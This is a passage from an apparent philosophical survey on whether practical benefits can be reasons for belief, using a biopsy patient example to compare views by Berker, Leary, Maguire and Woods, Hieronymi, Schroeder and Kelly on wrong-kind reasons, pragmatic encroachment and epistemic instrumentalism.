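Leary thinks this is implausible when the stakes are high. In her example, a demon will torture her and her loved ones if she believes that *Game of Thrones* was filmed in Dubrovnik, but she has just toured the filming locations there. She could lose the belief by reading misinformation. If she keeps it, she is open to practical criticism, and if she gives it up, she is open to epistemic criticism. The practical failure seems much worse, which suggests that the two are comparable. A separatist could answer that torture is so bad by practical standards that people mistake a practical judgement for a neutral one. But separatists would still have to say that neither failure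 is worse overall.

Even if Leary is right about the demon, the comparison does not provide a general rule. Berker argues that no plausible simple rule exists, because evidence and benefits combine differently. If a patient has equally strong reasons for two treatments, she may choose either but shouldn't refuse both, which Berker calls permissive balancing. If she has equally strong evidence that her lump is malignant and that it is benign, she should suspend judgement rather than believe either. He calls this prohibitive balancing.

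The benefits of beliefs follow the first pattern. Berker imagines offering someone $1,000 to believe that his office contains an odd number of books and $1,000 to disbelieve it. Suspending judgement would earn her nothing, so as far as the money is concerned, she should either believe it or disbelieve it, and it doesn't matter which.

Berker thinks evidentialists can easily explain this. If the money is really a reason to *bring about* a belief, it is a reason for action and balances like other reasons for action. Pragmatists need a different explanation, and those who believe in an overall verdict also need a way to combine the two patterns.

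### Rules for combining evidence and benefits

The obvious method of adding up the reasons for each attitude and choosing the attitude with the highest total can give the wrong verdict. Suppose that two equally reliable friends have counted Berker's books, and one reports an odd number while the other reports an even number. If each report has a weight of 5, believing "odd" and believing "even" each score 5, and suspending judgement scores 0. Replacing the reports with two bribes of the same weight, one for each belief, leaves the totals unchanged. The method must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, although the right response is to suspend judgement when given the reports and to take either bribe when offered the bribes.

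On another proposal, benefits count only when the evidence is balanced or nearly so. But balanced evidence already favours suspending judgement, so a bribe to believe "odd" doesn't break a tie between two acceptable options. Suppose the friends' reports conflict, and someone would get $1,000 either for believing "odd" or for suspending judgement. The money alone would allow either, but surely she should suspend. She should still suspend if believing "odd" paid an extra penny, though an extra million dollars might change the answer. Berker adds that the bonus needed should be larger when the conflicting reports are more reliable, so the strength of the evidence matters even when it is balanced.

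Reisner (2008) instead proposes a threshold. As Berker describes it, practical reasons alone determine the verdict if they are strong enough, and otherwise evidence alone does. Berker tests this proposal and several alternatives with cases in which one belief would be disastrous.

Suppose that believing her lump is malignant would be disastrous for the patient, that suspending judgement or believing it benign would do her no harm, and that a credence of 0.8 is high enough for belief. A reassuring scan lowers her credence in malignancy from 0.5 to 0.2. The biopsy result, which is four times as likely if the lump is malignant as if it is benign, brings it back to 0.5. A second, independent result of the same strength then raises it to 0.8.

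On Reisner's threshold view, the threatened disaster stops the evidence from counting, whatever the probability, so she may either suspend judgement or believe that the lump is benign. This seems wrong when the probability is 0.5. Without the threat, she would have to suspend judgement, and threatening disaster if she believes the lump *malignant* shouldn't make it acceptable to believe it benign.

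Berker finds a second version of the proposal in Reisner's article, with two stages of weighing. The first stage uses only the evidence and gives a bonus of fixed weight to the attitude that the evidence requires. The second stage weighs this bonus together with the practical reasons. Berker also considers an adaptation of an idea from Mark Schroeder, on which balanced evidence creates an extra reason to suspend judgement, so that all the reasons can go into one total.

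Berker doubts that this extra reason exists. It would have to outweigh both of the reasons that give rise to it, however strong they were, and counting it alongside them looks like counting the same evidence twice.

Chris Howard's rule, as Leary presents it, keeps a threshold, but both kinds of reason matter on either side of it. When the practical stakes are above the threshold, a person should choose the epistemically best of the practically best attitudes, and when they are below it, the order is reversed and she should choose the practically best of the epistemically best. In the patient's case, the disaster leaves two practically best attitudes, and she should choose between them on her evidence.

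| Credence that the lump is malignant | Threshold | Two stages | Extra reason to suspend | Howard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Suspend or believe benign | Believe benign | Believe benign | Believe benign |
| 0.5 | Suspend or believe benign | Suspend | Suspend | Suspend |
| 0.8 | Suspend or believe benign | Suspend or believe benign | Believe benign | Suspend |

The last row shows Berker's main objection to the two-stage rule and to the extra reason. At 0.5 the patient should not believe the lump is benign. On the two-stage rule, getting more evidence that it is malignant then makes it acceptable to believe it is benign. If balanced evidence creates an extra reason to suspend, the result is worse, because she then *has* to believe the lump is benign. The extra reason disappears once the evidence is no longer balanced, and the scan still provides some support for a benign lump.

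Howard's rule avoids this, because suspending judgement at a probability of 0.8 is closer to what the evidence supports than believing the opposite. But the rule still has a sharp threshold, so one more day of distress could change the verdict from believing the lump is malignant to avoiding that belief. As Leary states the rule, the threshold depends only on the practical stakes, so the same amount of distress would change the verdict whether the probability of malignancy were 0.8 or 0.999.

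In *How to Combine Epistemic and Practical Reason*, Bradley (2024) proposes that evidence determines a rational credence, which practical reasons can then shift. The result depends on how strong each kind of reason is and on how far apart the epistemically and practically best credences are. The patient's evidence would set her credence that the lump is benign at 0.2, and her distress might raise it. The theory has no thresholds or priority rules, so it avoids the sudden jumps. But if only a settled belief would relieve her distress, a compromise of 0.4 could be higher than her evidence supports and still too low to comfort her.

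### Belief as a game

Maguire and Woods think evidence and benefits interact without sharing a scale. They compare belief with chess. Suppose a passer-by threatens to punch you on the nose if you move your knight to f4. A chess computer can compare the move with other moves, but not with the punch. You can still decide by asking how much the move would improve your chance of winning and how much winning matters. You should play the move and take the punch in a world championship, but not in a friendly game.

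On Maguire and Woods's account, belief also has two levels. Evidence determines which attitude is correct, as the rules and strategy of chess determine which move is correct, and practical reasons determine whether a person ought to have that attitude. Both are normative reasons, but only practical reasons have what Maguire and Woods call authority, meaning that they determine what someone "just plain" ought to believe. Lee classes the view with Rinard's as robust pragmatism, though Maguire and Woods keep more of evidentialism than Rinard does. They object that her account turns evidence into a practical reason. If Jones tells you something, his testimony remains evidence even when it is important to know the truth. The pain of believing him counts against the practical reason to be right about the matter, not against his testimony.

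On this view, no sum of money can outweigh the biopsy result, because the bribe is weighed against the value of being right about the lump and never directly against the result. In an example from Maguire and Woods, someone has to choose which of two wires to cut, and has strong evidence that cutting the green one will blow up the building. An offer of $50 not to believe this is trivial compared with the value of avoiding an explosion. But suppose she can't affect the wires, and someone else will blow up the building if she has the correct belief about the green one. Her evidence is the same, but she now has more reason not to have the belief.

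Another pair of cases makes the view more plausible. In the first, a child is late home and the parent has evidence that the child is in danger. The parent may still be able to help, so it would be wrong to dismiss the evidence because the thought is terrible. In the second, the child has already died, and the parent has equally strong evidence that the child suffered. The parent can no longer help, and believing that the child suffered would be agonising. Maguire and Woods think it may be false that this parent ought to believe it. Other parents might prefer to know, but any difference in what they ought to believe would then depend on how the belief would affect them rather than on the evidence.

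Maguire and Woods admit that some implications are startling. Their view suggests that you ought to believe any claim if someone offers you enough money to believe it. The grieving parent who did believe that the child suffered would seem to be acting contrary to reason. Their view also treats idle truths much as Rinard's does. If nobody has anything to gain from a true belief on some question, a person has no more authoritative reason to believe the truth than to believe a falsehood. The false belief is still incorrect, and people may criticise it by the standards of evidence, just as they may criticise a bad move by a player who had good reason to lose the game.

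The analogy with chess can be questioned, because a person can refuse to play chess but can't stop having beliefs, and she can't easily treat what the evidence shows as merely the correct move in a game. Evidence is therefore harder to escape than the rules of chess, which may explain why the analogy seems to understate its importance. It doesn't follow that evidence has authority, since people can be unable to escape a standard without having good reason to meet it.

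#### A reply to the combination problem

Berker argues that robust pragmatists face the same problem as everyone else. If they say that the overall balance of evidence provides one practical reason, to believe as the evidence requires, that reason works just like the bonus in two-stage weighing. More evidence of malignancy could then again make it acceptable to believe that the lump is benign.

Maguire and Woods answer that a chess player who has good reason to avoid the best move should usually play the second-best one. The patient who can't bear to believe that her lump is malignant should therefore suspend judgement, because that is the next most accurate attitude. If uncertainty would also be unbearable, as it might be for someone who suspects a partner of infidelity, the practical reasons could favour disbelief.

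They don't commit to a measure of accuracy, but a simple one shows how the reply could work. On this measure, believing the lump malignant counts as 1, suspending judgement as 0.5 and believing it benign as 0. The truth is 1 if the lump is malignant and 0 if it is benign, and the error of an attitude is the square of its distance from the truth. At a credence of *p* in malignancy, the expected error is 1 − *p* for believing the lump malignant, *p* for believing it benign and always 0.25 for suspending judgement.

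| Credence that the lump is malignant | Error of believing malignant | Error of suspending | Error of believing benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

If accuracy is all that matters, the patient should believe that the lump is benign when the probability of malignancy is 0.2, suspend judgement at 0.5 and believe that it is malignant at 0.8. So balanced evidence favours suspending judgement, even though the rule only selects the option with the lowest total. If believing the lump malignant would be disastrous, she should suspend judgement at 0.8 as well. Suppose that uncertainty is also painful, by an amount that matters as much to her as 0.4 of error. Suspending judgement then has a total of 0.65, so she should believe the lump benign at 0.5 but still suspend judgement at 0.8. More evidence of malignancy never makes believing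 the lump benign a better option than it was before.

This rule is simple and avoids Berker's strange reversal, so the two patterns can be combined more neatly than he suggests. But it doesn't fit all his judgements. Conflicting reports from two reliable friends leave a person's credence at 0.5, just as having no reports might. Under the rule, the same bribe would be enough in both cases, whereas Berker thinks outweighing the conflicting reports should take a larger one. The rule also treats suspending judgement as a credence of 0.5, although he regards it as a distinct attitude.

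### Epistemic reasons for action

Separatists don't have to combine evidence and benefits, but they still have to explain why the two balance differently. They might say that epistemic reasons are prohibitive by nature and practical reasons permissive by nature. Berker replies that if practical reasons can favour beliefs, epistemic reasons should be able to favour actions, such as going to a library to find something out. These reasons balance permissively, since someone who wants to read about presidential impeachment may go to either of two equally good libraries. So whether reasons are epistemic doesn't determine how they balance.

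Leary attributes the difference to what the reasons favour. Evidence for a claim is necessarily evidence against its negation, but a reason to visit one library isn't necessarily a reason against visiting the other. This explains why neither of two opposite beliefs is better supported when the evidence is balanced. To show that people must then suspend judgement, she would need a further principle, such as that belief requires more support than opposition.

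If epistemic reasons for action exist, however, they seem to have very little influence. In one of Leary's examples, Lady Olenna has nothing to gain or lose from knowing how many roses are in her garden. If her handmaiden counts them and tells her there are 100, Leary thinks Lady Olenna ought to believe her. But if nobody has counted the roses, Lady Olenna doesn't seem obliged to count them, even if it would take only a couple of minutes and she has nothing better to do. Similarly, someone who has accidentally read how *Game of Thrones* ends ought to believe what she read, even though it ruins the surprise. But if she notices the spoiler warning in time, she has no duty to keep reading to get the evidence.

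Leary could deny that there are epistemic reasons for action, but she would have to explain why practical reasons can favour beliefs and actions while epistemic reasons can favour only beliefs. One explanation is that epistemic reasons come from a standard of correctness built into belief. She worries that this would make them like the rules of chess, which have no authority over someone with no reason to play. Another explanation is that an epistemic reason raises the probability that something is true, and actions can't be true. But suspended judgements and credences can't be true either, and people surely have epistemic reasons for those.

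Leary's solution is that there are epistemic reasons for almost every action, because almost anything a person does gives her evidence about something. Doing jumping jacks gives her evidence about how many she has done, and looking at the sky gives her evidence about birds. Leary adds that any body of evidence supports infinitely many claims. Evidence that three jackdaws are flying overhead also supports the claims that there are three jackdaws or three crows, that things are moving through the air, and so on. She infers that people nearly always have equally strong epistemic reasons for every available action. Since such reasons balance permissively, Lady Olenna may count the roses or do something else.

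The inference from infinity is doubtful. Leary accepts that it also implies we have no stronger epistemic reason to visit a large library than a small one. Yet anyone who wanted only to learn about the world would have good reason to prefer the large one, so the number of claims supported can't be all that matters. Leary also allows that, in rare cases, one action provides much more evidence than the others, as a research project about the whole universe would compared with counting the flowers in the Montreal Botanical Garden. If the two libraries are equal because each supports infinitely many claims, these projects should be equal too.

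Robust pragmatists avoid the problem because they think every reason to gather evidence is practical. Lady Olenna has no reason to count the roses if she has nothing to gain from the answer. But for the same reason, they have to say she has no authoritative reason to believe her handmaiden.

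## The wrong-kind-of-reasons problem

Suppose an evil demon will punish you unless you admire him. The threat gives you a powerful reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, and many evidentialists put the patient's distress in the same class. Such reasons are easier to recognise than to define, and philosophers disagree about whether they are really reasons for the attitude.

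### The demon and the definition of value

The demon began as a problem for fitting-attitude theories of value. On these theories, something is valuable if it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as admiration or desire. Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, describes the aim as reducing facts about value to facts about how it is appropriate to respond. The reduction would be circular if admiration were fitting only because its object was valuable. One version, the buck-passing account, avoids this circle by defining a valuable thing as one with properties, other than its value, that give people reasons for favourable attitudes. For instance, a surgeon's skill is a reason to admire her, and being admirable consists in having such properties.

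On this definition the demon is admirable too, because his threat is a reason to admire him. Defenders of the theory therefore have to count only reasons of the right kind. But they can't define those as the reasons that come from whatever makes an object valuable, because value is what they are trying to explain. One of the first ideas in Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's "The Strike of the Demon" (2004) is that a right-kind reason must come from a property of the object. Hieronymi's "The Wrong Kind of Reason" (2005) explains why this fails. The demon in the 2004 paper demands admiration for his determination to punish anyone who refuses it, and that determination is one of his own properties.

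Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson had already noticed in 2000 that the difficulty extends beyond attitudes of valuing. They write of "norms of fittingness", which differ from one attitude to another. In the case of amusement, if laughing at a funny joke would hurt someone's feelings, that is a good reason not to laugh, but the joke is still funny.

### The same pattern in belief and intention

Hieronymi uses the example of a butler suspected of a crime. His desire for revenge is a reason to believe he is guilty. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar. Believing he is guilty would save your life, but that benefit isn't evidence that he did it. Similarly, an intention to retaliate may be worth having because it deters attack, even if retaliating would be pointless after an attack. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the fortune is a reward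 for intending to drink the toxin, not a reason to drink it.

Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, lists four marks of wrong-kind reasons. It is harder to form an attitude for a wrong-kind reason than for a right-kind one. Wrong-kind reasons don't make the attitude more rational as an attitude of its type. They don't bear on whether it is correct, although Schroeder admits that correctness is a disputed notion for intentions. And they have a recognisable "flavour" that makes cases involving different attitudes seem alike. The patient's distress has all four marks. She can't easily believe that her lump is benign in order to feel better, the belief would not be epistemically rational if she did, and her relief is irrelevant to whether it is true. Her position also feels much like that of someone trying to earn the toxin fortune.

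Heuer thinks these marks are unreliable. It may be very hard to believe that your best friend committed a terrible crime, or to accept your own biopsy result, but the evidence is still the right kind of reason. Misleading evidence counts against the mark of correctness, because it is a right-kind reason for an incorrect belief. Heuer replaces the mark of difficulty with the stricter test of whether a person can *reason* from the consideration to the attitude.

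Some attitudes, such as imagining, don't fit the pattern. If someone asks you to imagine that there is no heaven, the request is a good reason to imagine it, and evidence about heaven is irrelevant. Likewise, the patient may properly imagine that her lump is benign because the thought soothes her. Since relief can be a proper reason for other states of mind, if it is the wrong kind of reason to *believe* that the lump is benign, the explanation must lie in something about belief in particular.

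### Object-given and state-given reasons

Derek Parfit distinguished object-given reasons, which come from facts about an attitude's object, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about having that attitude. Christian Piller draws much the same distinction between content-related and attitude-related reasons. The natural proposal is that object-given reasons are the right kind and state-given reasons the wrong kind. The patient hopes to believe that her lump is benign. The biopsy result bears on whether it is benign, so it is an object-given reason. Relief from distress would come from believing it, so that relief is a state-given reason.

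The proposal gives the right verdict on the patient, but Hieronymi points out that a single fact can be a reason of both kinds. In an extreme case, someone believes "this very belief is good to have", and whatever shows that the belief is good to have also shows that it is true. More ordinary cases arise because true beliefs are often useful. The biopsy result shows that the lump is probably malignant, and so also shows that believing this would probably help the patient choose a treatment.

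It is also unclear what it means for a reason to bear on an object. Schroeder observes that, on a common view, beliefs and intentions can have the same object. Suppose the patient sees her name on a surgeon's list for next week. This bears on the proposition that she will have an operation, and it is a right-kind reason to believe that she will, but not to *intend* to. A right-kind reason must therefore bear on the object in the way appropriate to the attitude, and the label "object-given" doesn't specify what that way is.

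Calling the benefits of a belief "state-given" also doesn't explain why they would not be reasons for it. If a reason is any consideration that counts in favour of something, then the benefits of a belief are reasons to have it, just as the benefits of a lecture are reasons to attend.

### Answering a question and managing a state

Hieronymi responds by redefining a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. On her account, some attitudes amount to having settled a question. If the patient asks whether her lump is malignant and settles on yes, she thereby believes that it is malignant. The right kind of reasons for such an attitude are those that bear, or that the person takes to bear, on the question she settles in adopting it. Hieronymi calls these reasons constitutive and all others extrinsic.

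The biopsy result bears on whether the lump is malignant, while the patient's distress bears on whether it would be good to believe that the lump is benign. If she finds the distress completely convincing as a reason, she will believe that *it would be good to believe* the lump is benign, but she can still be nearly certain that it is malignant. This explains the difference better than the labels did, because it identifies what the patient would accomplish by accepting each reason.

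The patient can still act on her distress, for example by visiting a hypnotist. Hieronymi distinguishes the control people have when they form an attitude by answering a question from the control they have when they act on themselves to produce it, which she elsewhere calls managerial control. Managerial control resembles the control people have over the furniture in a room. Someone else could exercise it on the patient's behalf, since drugs, hypnosis or training may produce a state from outside. The patient's distress is an ordinary reason for such actions. According to Hieronymi, reasons for actions don't divide into right and wrong kinds, because anything that counts in favour of visiting the hypnotist bears on whether to visit.

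Whether a reason is of the right kind is a separate question from whether it is a good reason. Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, imagines someone believing that today will go well because she is a Capricorn. If she takes her star sign to bear on how the day will go, it is a bad reason of the right kind. The fact that the belief would make her feel better is a good reason of the wrong kind, much like a reason to take an aspirin. Calling it a reason of the wrong kind therefore doesn't belittle her distress. The same point prevents Hieronymi's account from rescuing fitting-attitude theories, because bad reasons of the right kind, like reasons of the wrong kind, don't make anything valuable. Hieronymi doubts that those theories can overcome the problem.

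In *Reasons Wrong and Right*, Sharadin (2015) objects that the account doesn't cover the attitudes with which the debate began. Someone can settle every question about whether Lara is generous and courageous without admiring her, because admiration is partly a feeling. He thinks fear is an even clearer case. Danger is the right kind of reason to be afraid of something and a bribe is the wrong kind, but settling questions never amounts to being afraid. Hieronymi had anticipated some of this, noting that people can be asked why they admire someone and suggesting that the answers would reveal a set of questions that admiration settles. For resentment, she lists questions about whether the wrong was genuine, the standing of the wrongdoer and the victim, and whether the wrong still matters. Her suggestion seems plausible for resentment but much less so for fear.

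If Sharadin is right, Hieronymi's account isn't general, though it may still be correct about belief. Heuer doubts that there is one general problem to solve. Suppose a knowledgeable friend assures you that a medical researcher is brilliant. You can rationally come to admire the researcher by reasoning from what your friend said. But your friend's word isn't part of what makes the researcher admirable, so for a theory of value it is the wrong kind of reason. For belief, testimony is a clear example of the right kind of reason. A solution to the demon case therefore need not settle anything about the patient's case.

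### Waiting for the next test

Schroeder argues that some state-given reasons are of the right kind, and one of his examples is a biopsy. His doctor finds a suspicious spot on his skin and sends a sample to a laboratory. Earlier spots have all turned out benign, so this one probably is too, but it makes sense for him to wait for the report before concluding that. The fact that a report is coming isn't evidence either way, but it is a reason not to make up his mind yet. Schroeder thinks this reason has the marks of the right kind, since waiting for the report is easy and rational. By contrast, if someone offered him $1,000 to remain undecided about a question on which all the evidence was in, he would find that hard to do, at least directly.

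The patient's case shows how a reason to wait can fail to be evidence. After her first result, her credence that the lump is malignant is 0.8. She then learns that a second, independent test of the same accuracy will come back on Friday. It has a 0.68 probability of pointing to malignancy, which would raise her credence to about 0.94, and a 0.32 probability of pointing to a benign lump, which would lower it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these credences is exactly 0.8, so learning about the test shouldn't change her credence today. But the nearly one-in-three chance that Friday's result will reopen the question is a reason not to treat it as closed now.

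Schroeder also argues on structural grounds that evidence for and against a claim cannot be the only right-kind reason bearing on belief in it. If it were, everything that counted against believing the lump malignant would also count in favour of believing it benign. But a person can hold neither belief, and something must be able to favour that option. Schroeder concludes that the benefits of being undecided can sometimes be right-kind reasons, even though they are benefits of being in a particular state of mind.

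Schroeder then needs to separate such benefits from bribes. He earlier proposed that right-kind reasons are those that everyone engaged in having an attitude shares just because they are engaged in it. The biopsy result would be a reason for anyone forming a view about the lump, while the distress would be a reason only for the patient. Sharadin argues that Schroeder can't establish both that these shared reasons exist and that they match the right-kind reasons. Schroeder himself became agnostic about the details.

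He later suggests that right-kind benefits and costs are connected with an attitude's distinctive role. The role of full belief is to close off uncertainty so that people have something to rely on in their reasoning. If the patient makes up her mind too early, she may ignore Friday's result, and this harm would occur *because* her belief was playing its role. A bribe, by contrast, pays the same amount whether or not the belief plays any role in her thinking.

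The patient's distress is harder to exclude than a bribe. Believing that her lump is malignant upsets her largely because she then treats the matter as settled and starts planning around it, which is what full belief is supposed to make people do. If every harm that arose in this way were a right-kind reason, her distress would be a right-kind reason against the belief. Schroeder could avoid this by counting only the harms of relying on something false or missing later evidence, but then belief's distinctive role would no longer be enough to identify the right-kind reasons. He offers his suggestion only as the outline of a theory.

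#### Hieronymi's reply

Hieronymi objects to Schroeder's reliance on the four marks. They may help in finding a theory, but a good theory can reclassify things that have them, just as a robot at Disneyland can quack without being a duck. She sets aside his examples about belief and discusses those about intention. In one, Schroeder is wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow, and his brother will call later today to tell him whether he will be there. On Hieronymi's view, Schroeder is considering whether to drive, not whether to lack an intention, and he doesn't yet know enough to decide. One could say the same of the biopsy case, where the patient thinks about her lump and finds that her present evidence doesn't settle the question.

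In another example, Schroeder has a reason to decide at once whether to drive to Los Angeles, because his wife needs to know whether she can have the car tomorrow. She doesn't mind what the answer is, and her need doesn't bear on whether he should go. Hieronymi therefore treats her need as a reason to *get the decision made*, which a person can resolve to do and then fail to do out of indecision.

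In *State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder responds to other critics by giving up one of his original cases, in which he has to choose a graduate school while his smoke alarm is going off. He now agrees that the alarm is only a reason not to deliberate, because if he had already decided, it would equally be a reason not to reconsider. News of his brother's call is different, since it would also count against a decision he had already made. Similarly, if the patient concluded on Monday that her lump was malignant and learned on Tuesday about Friday's test, she would have a reason to reopen the question.

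Hieronymi can accept this, because she can say that the evidence that seemed sufficient on Monday is no longer sufficient on Tuesday. Schroeder's answer to such replies is that if a coming test raises the standard for sufficient evidence and a bribe doesn't, there are right and wrong kinds of considerations for raising the standard, and someone still has to explain the difference.

This dispute is about reasons *against* belief. Schroeder's biopsy example does not challenge the principle that a right-kind reason to believe a claim must be evidence for it. He thinks intentions are different, because people sometimes have to make up their minds in order to act, but can always, in principle, act without a belief on the question. So even if he is right about waiting, the patient's distress is not a right-kind reason to believe that her lump is benign.

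### When mistakes are costly

The harm a mistake would do can also be a reason to wait. In a standard example, you drive past the bank on a Friday with your pay cheque. The queue is long, and you recall that the bank is open on Saturdays. If it doesn't matter when you deposit the cheque, you can reasonably drive home and come back tomorrow. But if you will lose your house unless you deposit it before Sunday, you should check the opening hours first. John Hawthorne, Jason Stanley, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath accept pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes can affect whether you *know* that the bank will be open, because you need more evidence when more depends on it.

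Schroeder goes further and treats the stakes as an epistemic reason against the belief. They count strongly against believing the bank will be open on Saturday, but much less strongly against believing it will be closed, since that mistake would only mean spending some time in the queue. He infers that the stakes can't merely be a reason to avoid making up your mind, which would count equally against both beliefs. Many epistemologists reject encroachment because they think only evidence, or at least only factors connected with truth, can affect epistemic rationality. Schroeder replies that they are assuming the theory he disputes.

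A simple model shows the difference between pragmatic encroachment and pragmatism about reasons. Suppose that, compared with leaving the question open, relying on the belief that her lump is benign will make the patient 1 unit better off if it is benign and 9 units worse off if it is malignant, because she will delay treatment. At a credence of *p* that the lump is benign, the expected value of relying on the belief is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. If delay were more dangerous and made her 19 units worse off, she would need a credence above 0.95. The stakes determine how much evidence she needs, but only evidence can raise her credence to the required level.

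A pragmatist about reasons also counts the comfort of believing that the lump is benign. She would get this comfort whether or not the belief was true, so its value isn't multiplied by a probability. Suppose it is worth 8 units:

| Credence that the lump is benign | Value of the belief, counting stakes only | Value of the belief, counting stakes and comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 4 |
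| 0.95 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

At a credence of 0.2, comfort makes the belief worth having although the evidence is against it. Encroachment alone doesn't have this result as long as belief always requires a credence above one half. Its defenders would have to add that minimum to the model, because the standard could otherwise fall too low when an error would do little harm. The patient's distress also isn't a harm that results from error, because believing that her lump is malignant would upset her as much if the belief were true as if it were false.

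Evidentialists can accept that the stakes affect belief if they only determine how much evidence is sufficient. If Schroeder is right that the stakes are themselves epistemic reasons, strict evidentialism is false. But in the patient's case, those reasons would make it harder to justify believing that the lump is benign.

### Are wrong-kind reasons still reasons for belief?

Even a perfect test for wrong-kind reasons would not show that they aren't reasons for belief. Reisner separates what a reason is a reason *for* from what makes it a reason. If you are on safari and see a rhino charging at you, the charge is a reason to believe that the rhino is angry and also a reason to dive behind your Land Rover. It is a reason for belief simply because it favours a belief, and it is a further fact that it does so by being evidence. An evidentialist therefore needs a separate argument that only evidence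 can favour a belief in the relevant way. The requirement that people be able to respond to their reasons would supply one, but that requirement is disputed.

Hieronymi comes close to the usual evidentialist reply, which is that the benefits of a belief are reasons to bring it about. She allows that these benefits can justify the belief in a sense, but only by justifying whatever the person does to bring it about, just as the usefulness of sleeping or falling in love might justify steps toward either.

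Reisner objects to this reply with what he calls the argument from blocked ascent. Suppose believing something would save the world, but only if you neither cause yourself to believe it nor have any attitude towards believing it, such as wanting to. You then have no reason to cause the belief or to want it. The evidentialist seems forced to conclude that nothing counts in favour of your having a belief that would save the world. The patient could be in a similar position if believing her lump was benign would comfort her only when the belief came unsought.

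An evidentialist can answer that the patient's having the belief would be good, just as rain would be good for a farmer, but that this doesn't give anybody a reason. Hieronymi suggests something similar about cases, raised by Philip Pettit, in which it is impossible to bring a belief about. She suggests that the benefits then justify the belief only in the sense that they *would* justify producing it if anyone could. Both answers are coherent, but an evidentialist who gives the first must deny that everything that counts in favour of a belief is a reason for it, and so must abandon the definition of a reason with which most of the participants began. Hieronymi openly abandons that definition, but the theory of reasons she offers instead needs its own defence.

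Her distinction does prove that being convinced a belief would be good to have is different from having it, and that no increase in the benefit will turn the conviction into the belief. Most pragmatists can accept this, because they claim only that the benefit helps to determine what someone ought to believe.

The distinction also doesn't prove that evidence and benefit are fundamentally different. Schroeder notes that evidence for a claim makes it more likely that someone who believes the claim will be reasoning from a truth. If reasoning from truths is beneficial, evidence is connected with a benefit that comes from belief's role in reasoning. The right kind of reasons for belief could then be practical reasons of a special sort, much as instrumentalists hold.

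## Does evidence matter only because true beliefs are useful?

Epistemic instrumentalists hold that evidence gives people reasons for belief because following it serves a goal. A map should affect which road the patient takes because it helps her get where she wants to go, and instrumentalists explain in much the same way why the biopsy result should affect what she believes. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, contrast this view with intrinsicalism, on which it is a basic fact that people have reason to believe what their evidence supports. Instrumentalists hope to avoid such unexplained facts by relying only on the relation between means and ends. They can also explain reasons for belief and reasons for action in the same way.

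### True belief as the goal, or everything a person wants

Instrumentalists disagree about which goal matters. Foley accepts that a bribe could be a reason to believe that the earth is flat, but he ties *epistemic* rationality to a narrower goal. Berker (2013) reports in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that this goal is to believe now what is true and not to believe now what is false. It needs both parts because someone who cared only about having true beliefs could get them all by believing every claim and its negation. Given this goal, the biopsy result favours believing that the lump is malignant, since at a credence of 0.8 that belief is probably true. The patient's distress doesn't bear on this goal, so it isn't an epistemic reason, though it may be a reason of another sort.

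Other instrumentalists appeal to all of a person's goals. The patient wants the right treatment, time to arrange her affairs and perhaps simply to know, and following her evidence serves all these goals. But she also wants to sleep at night, and a comforting belief might help her do so. If evidence matters because it serves her goals, the relief that belief would bring seems to matter in the same way, unless her goals support only a general policy of following the evidence.

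Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, concedes that the usual appeals to naturalism will not persuade opponents and offers an "Argument from Coincidence" instead. Believing in line with the evidence is useful, and people also have reasons to do it. Instrumentalists can say that the usefulness explains the reasons, but Cowie argues that everyone else has to accept an embarrassing coincidence.

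An evidentialist can answer that evidence indicates what is true, and true beliefs generally help people get what they want, so it is no accident that following the evidence is useful. If truth is also the standard of correctness for belief, as Shah holds, the connection between evidence and truth also explains why evidence gives people reasons to believe. But this answer works only if a standard of correctness can give people reasons by itself, which Maguire and Woods deny when they compare belief to chess. Cowie's argument therefore shows that evidentialists have something to explain, but not that usefulness is the explanation.

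### Truths that nobody needs

Kelly (2003) objects that people can have reasons to believe things even when doing so serves none of their goals. In one of his cases, a friend gives away the ending of a whodunit to a filmgoer. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, a 2011 seminar handout, suggests a reply. The filmgoer may have the goal of believing the truth about the ending but want the surprise more. The outweighed goal could still explain her reason for belief.

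This reply fails where a person has no preference. Kelly does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Having true rather than false beliefs about these matters would not help him achieve any of his goals. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has the same epistemic reasons to believe it as someone who set out to discover the answer.

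Kelly argues that even if belief aims at truth, it doesn't follow that someone with a belief on a question has the goal of getting it right. A heart aims to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that pumping blood is one of the person's own aims. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* adds that the evidence about Russell is a reason even before a person has any belief on the subject.

Several instrumentalists reply that nobody is as indifferent as Kelly supposes. Hilary Kornblith points out that whatever people want, they have to work out the consequences of their choices, even when choosing between two toasters, and true beliefs help them do this. Schroeder suggests that beliefs are so interconnected that a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead, through other mistakes, to trouble getting new shoes. But a good astronomy book gives its reader a strong reason to believe what it says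 about the moons, while a tiny risk of trouble in a shoe shop seems to give only a very weak one. Instrumentalists who rely on such connections must explain why the strength of a reason for belief depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the importance of being right.

Michelle Dyke appeals to the goals of a person's social group. On her view, a community needs standards for forming beliefs, and its members have reasons to follow them whatever they individually want. But the community may care as little as Kelly does about whether Russell was left-handed. If so, Dyke's reply depends on the standard being useful in general.

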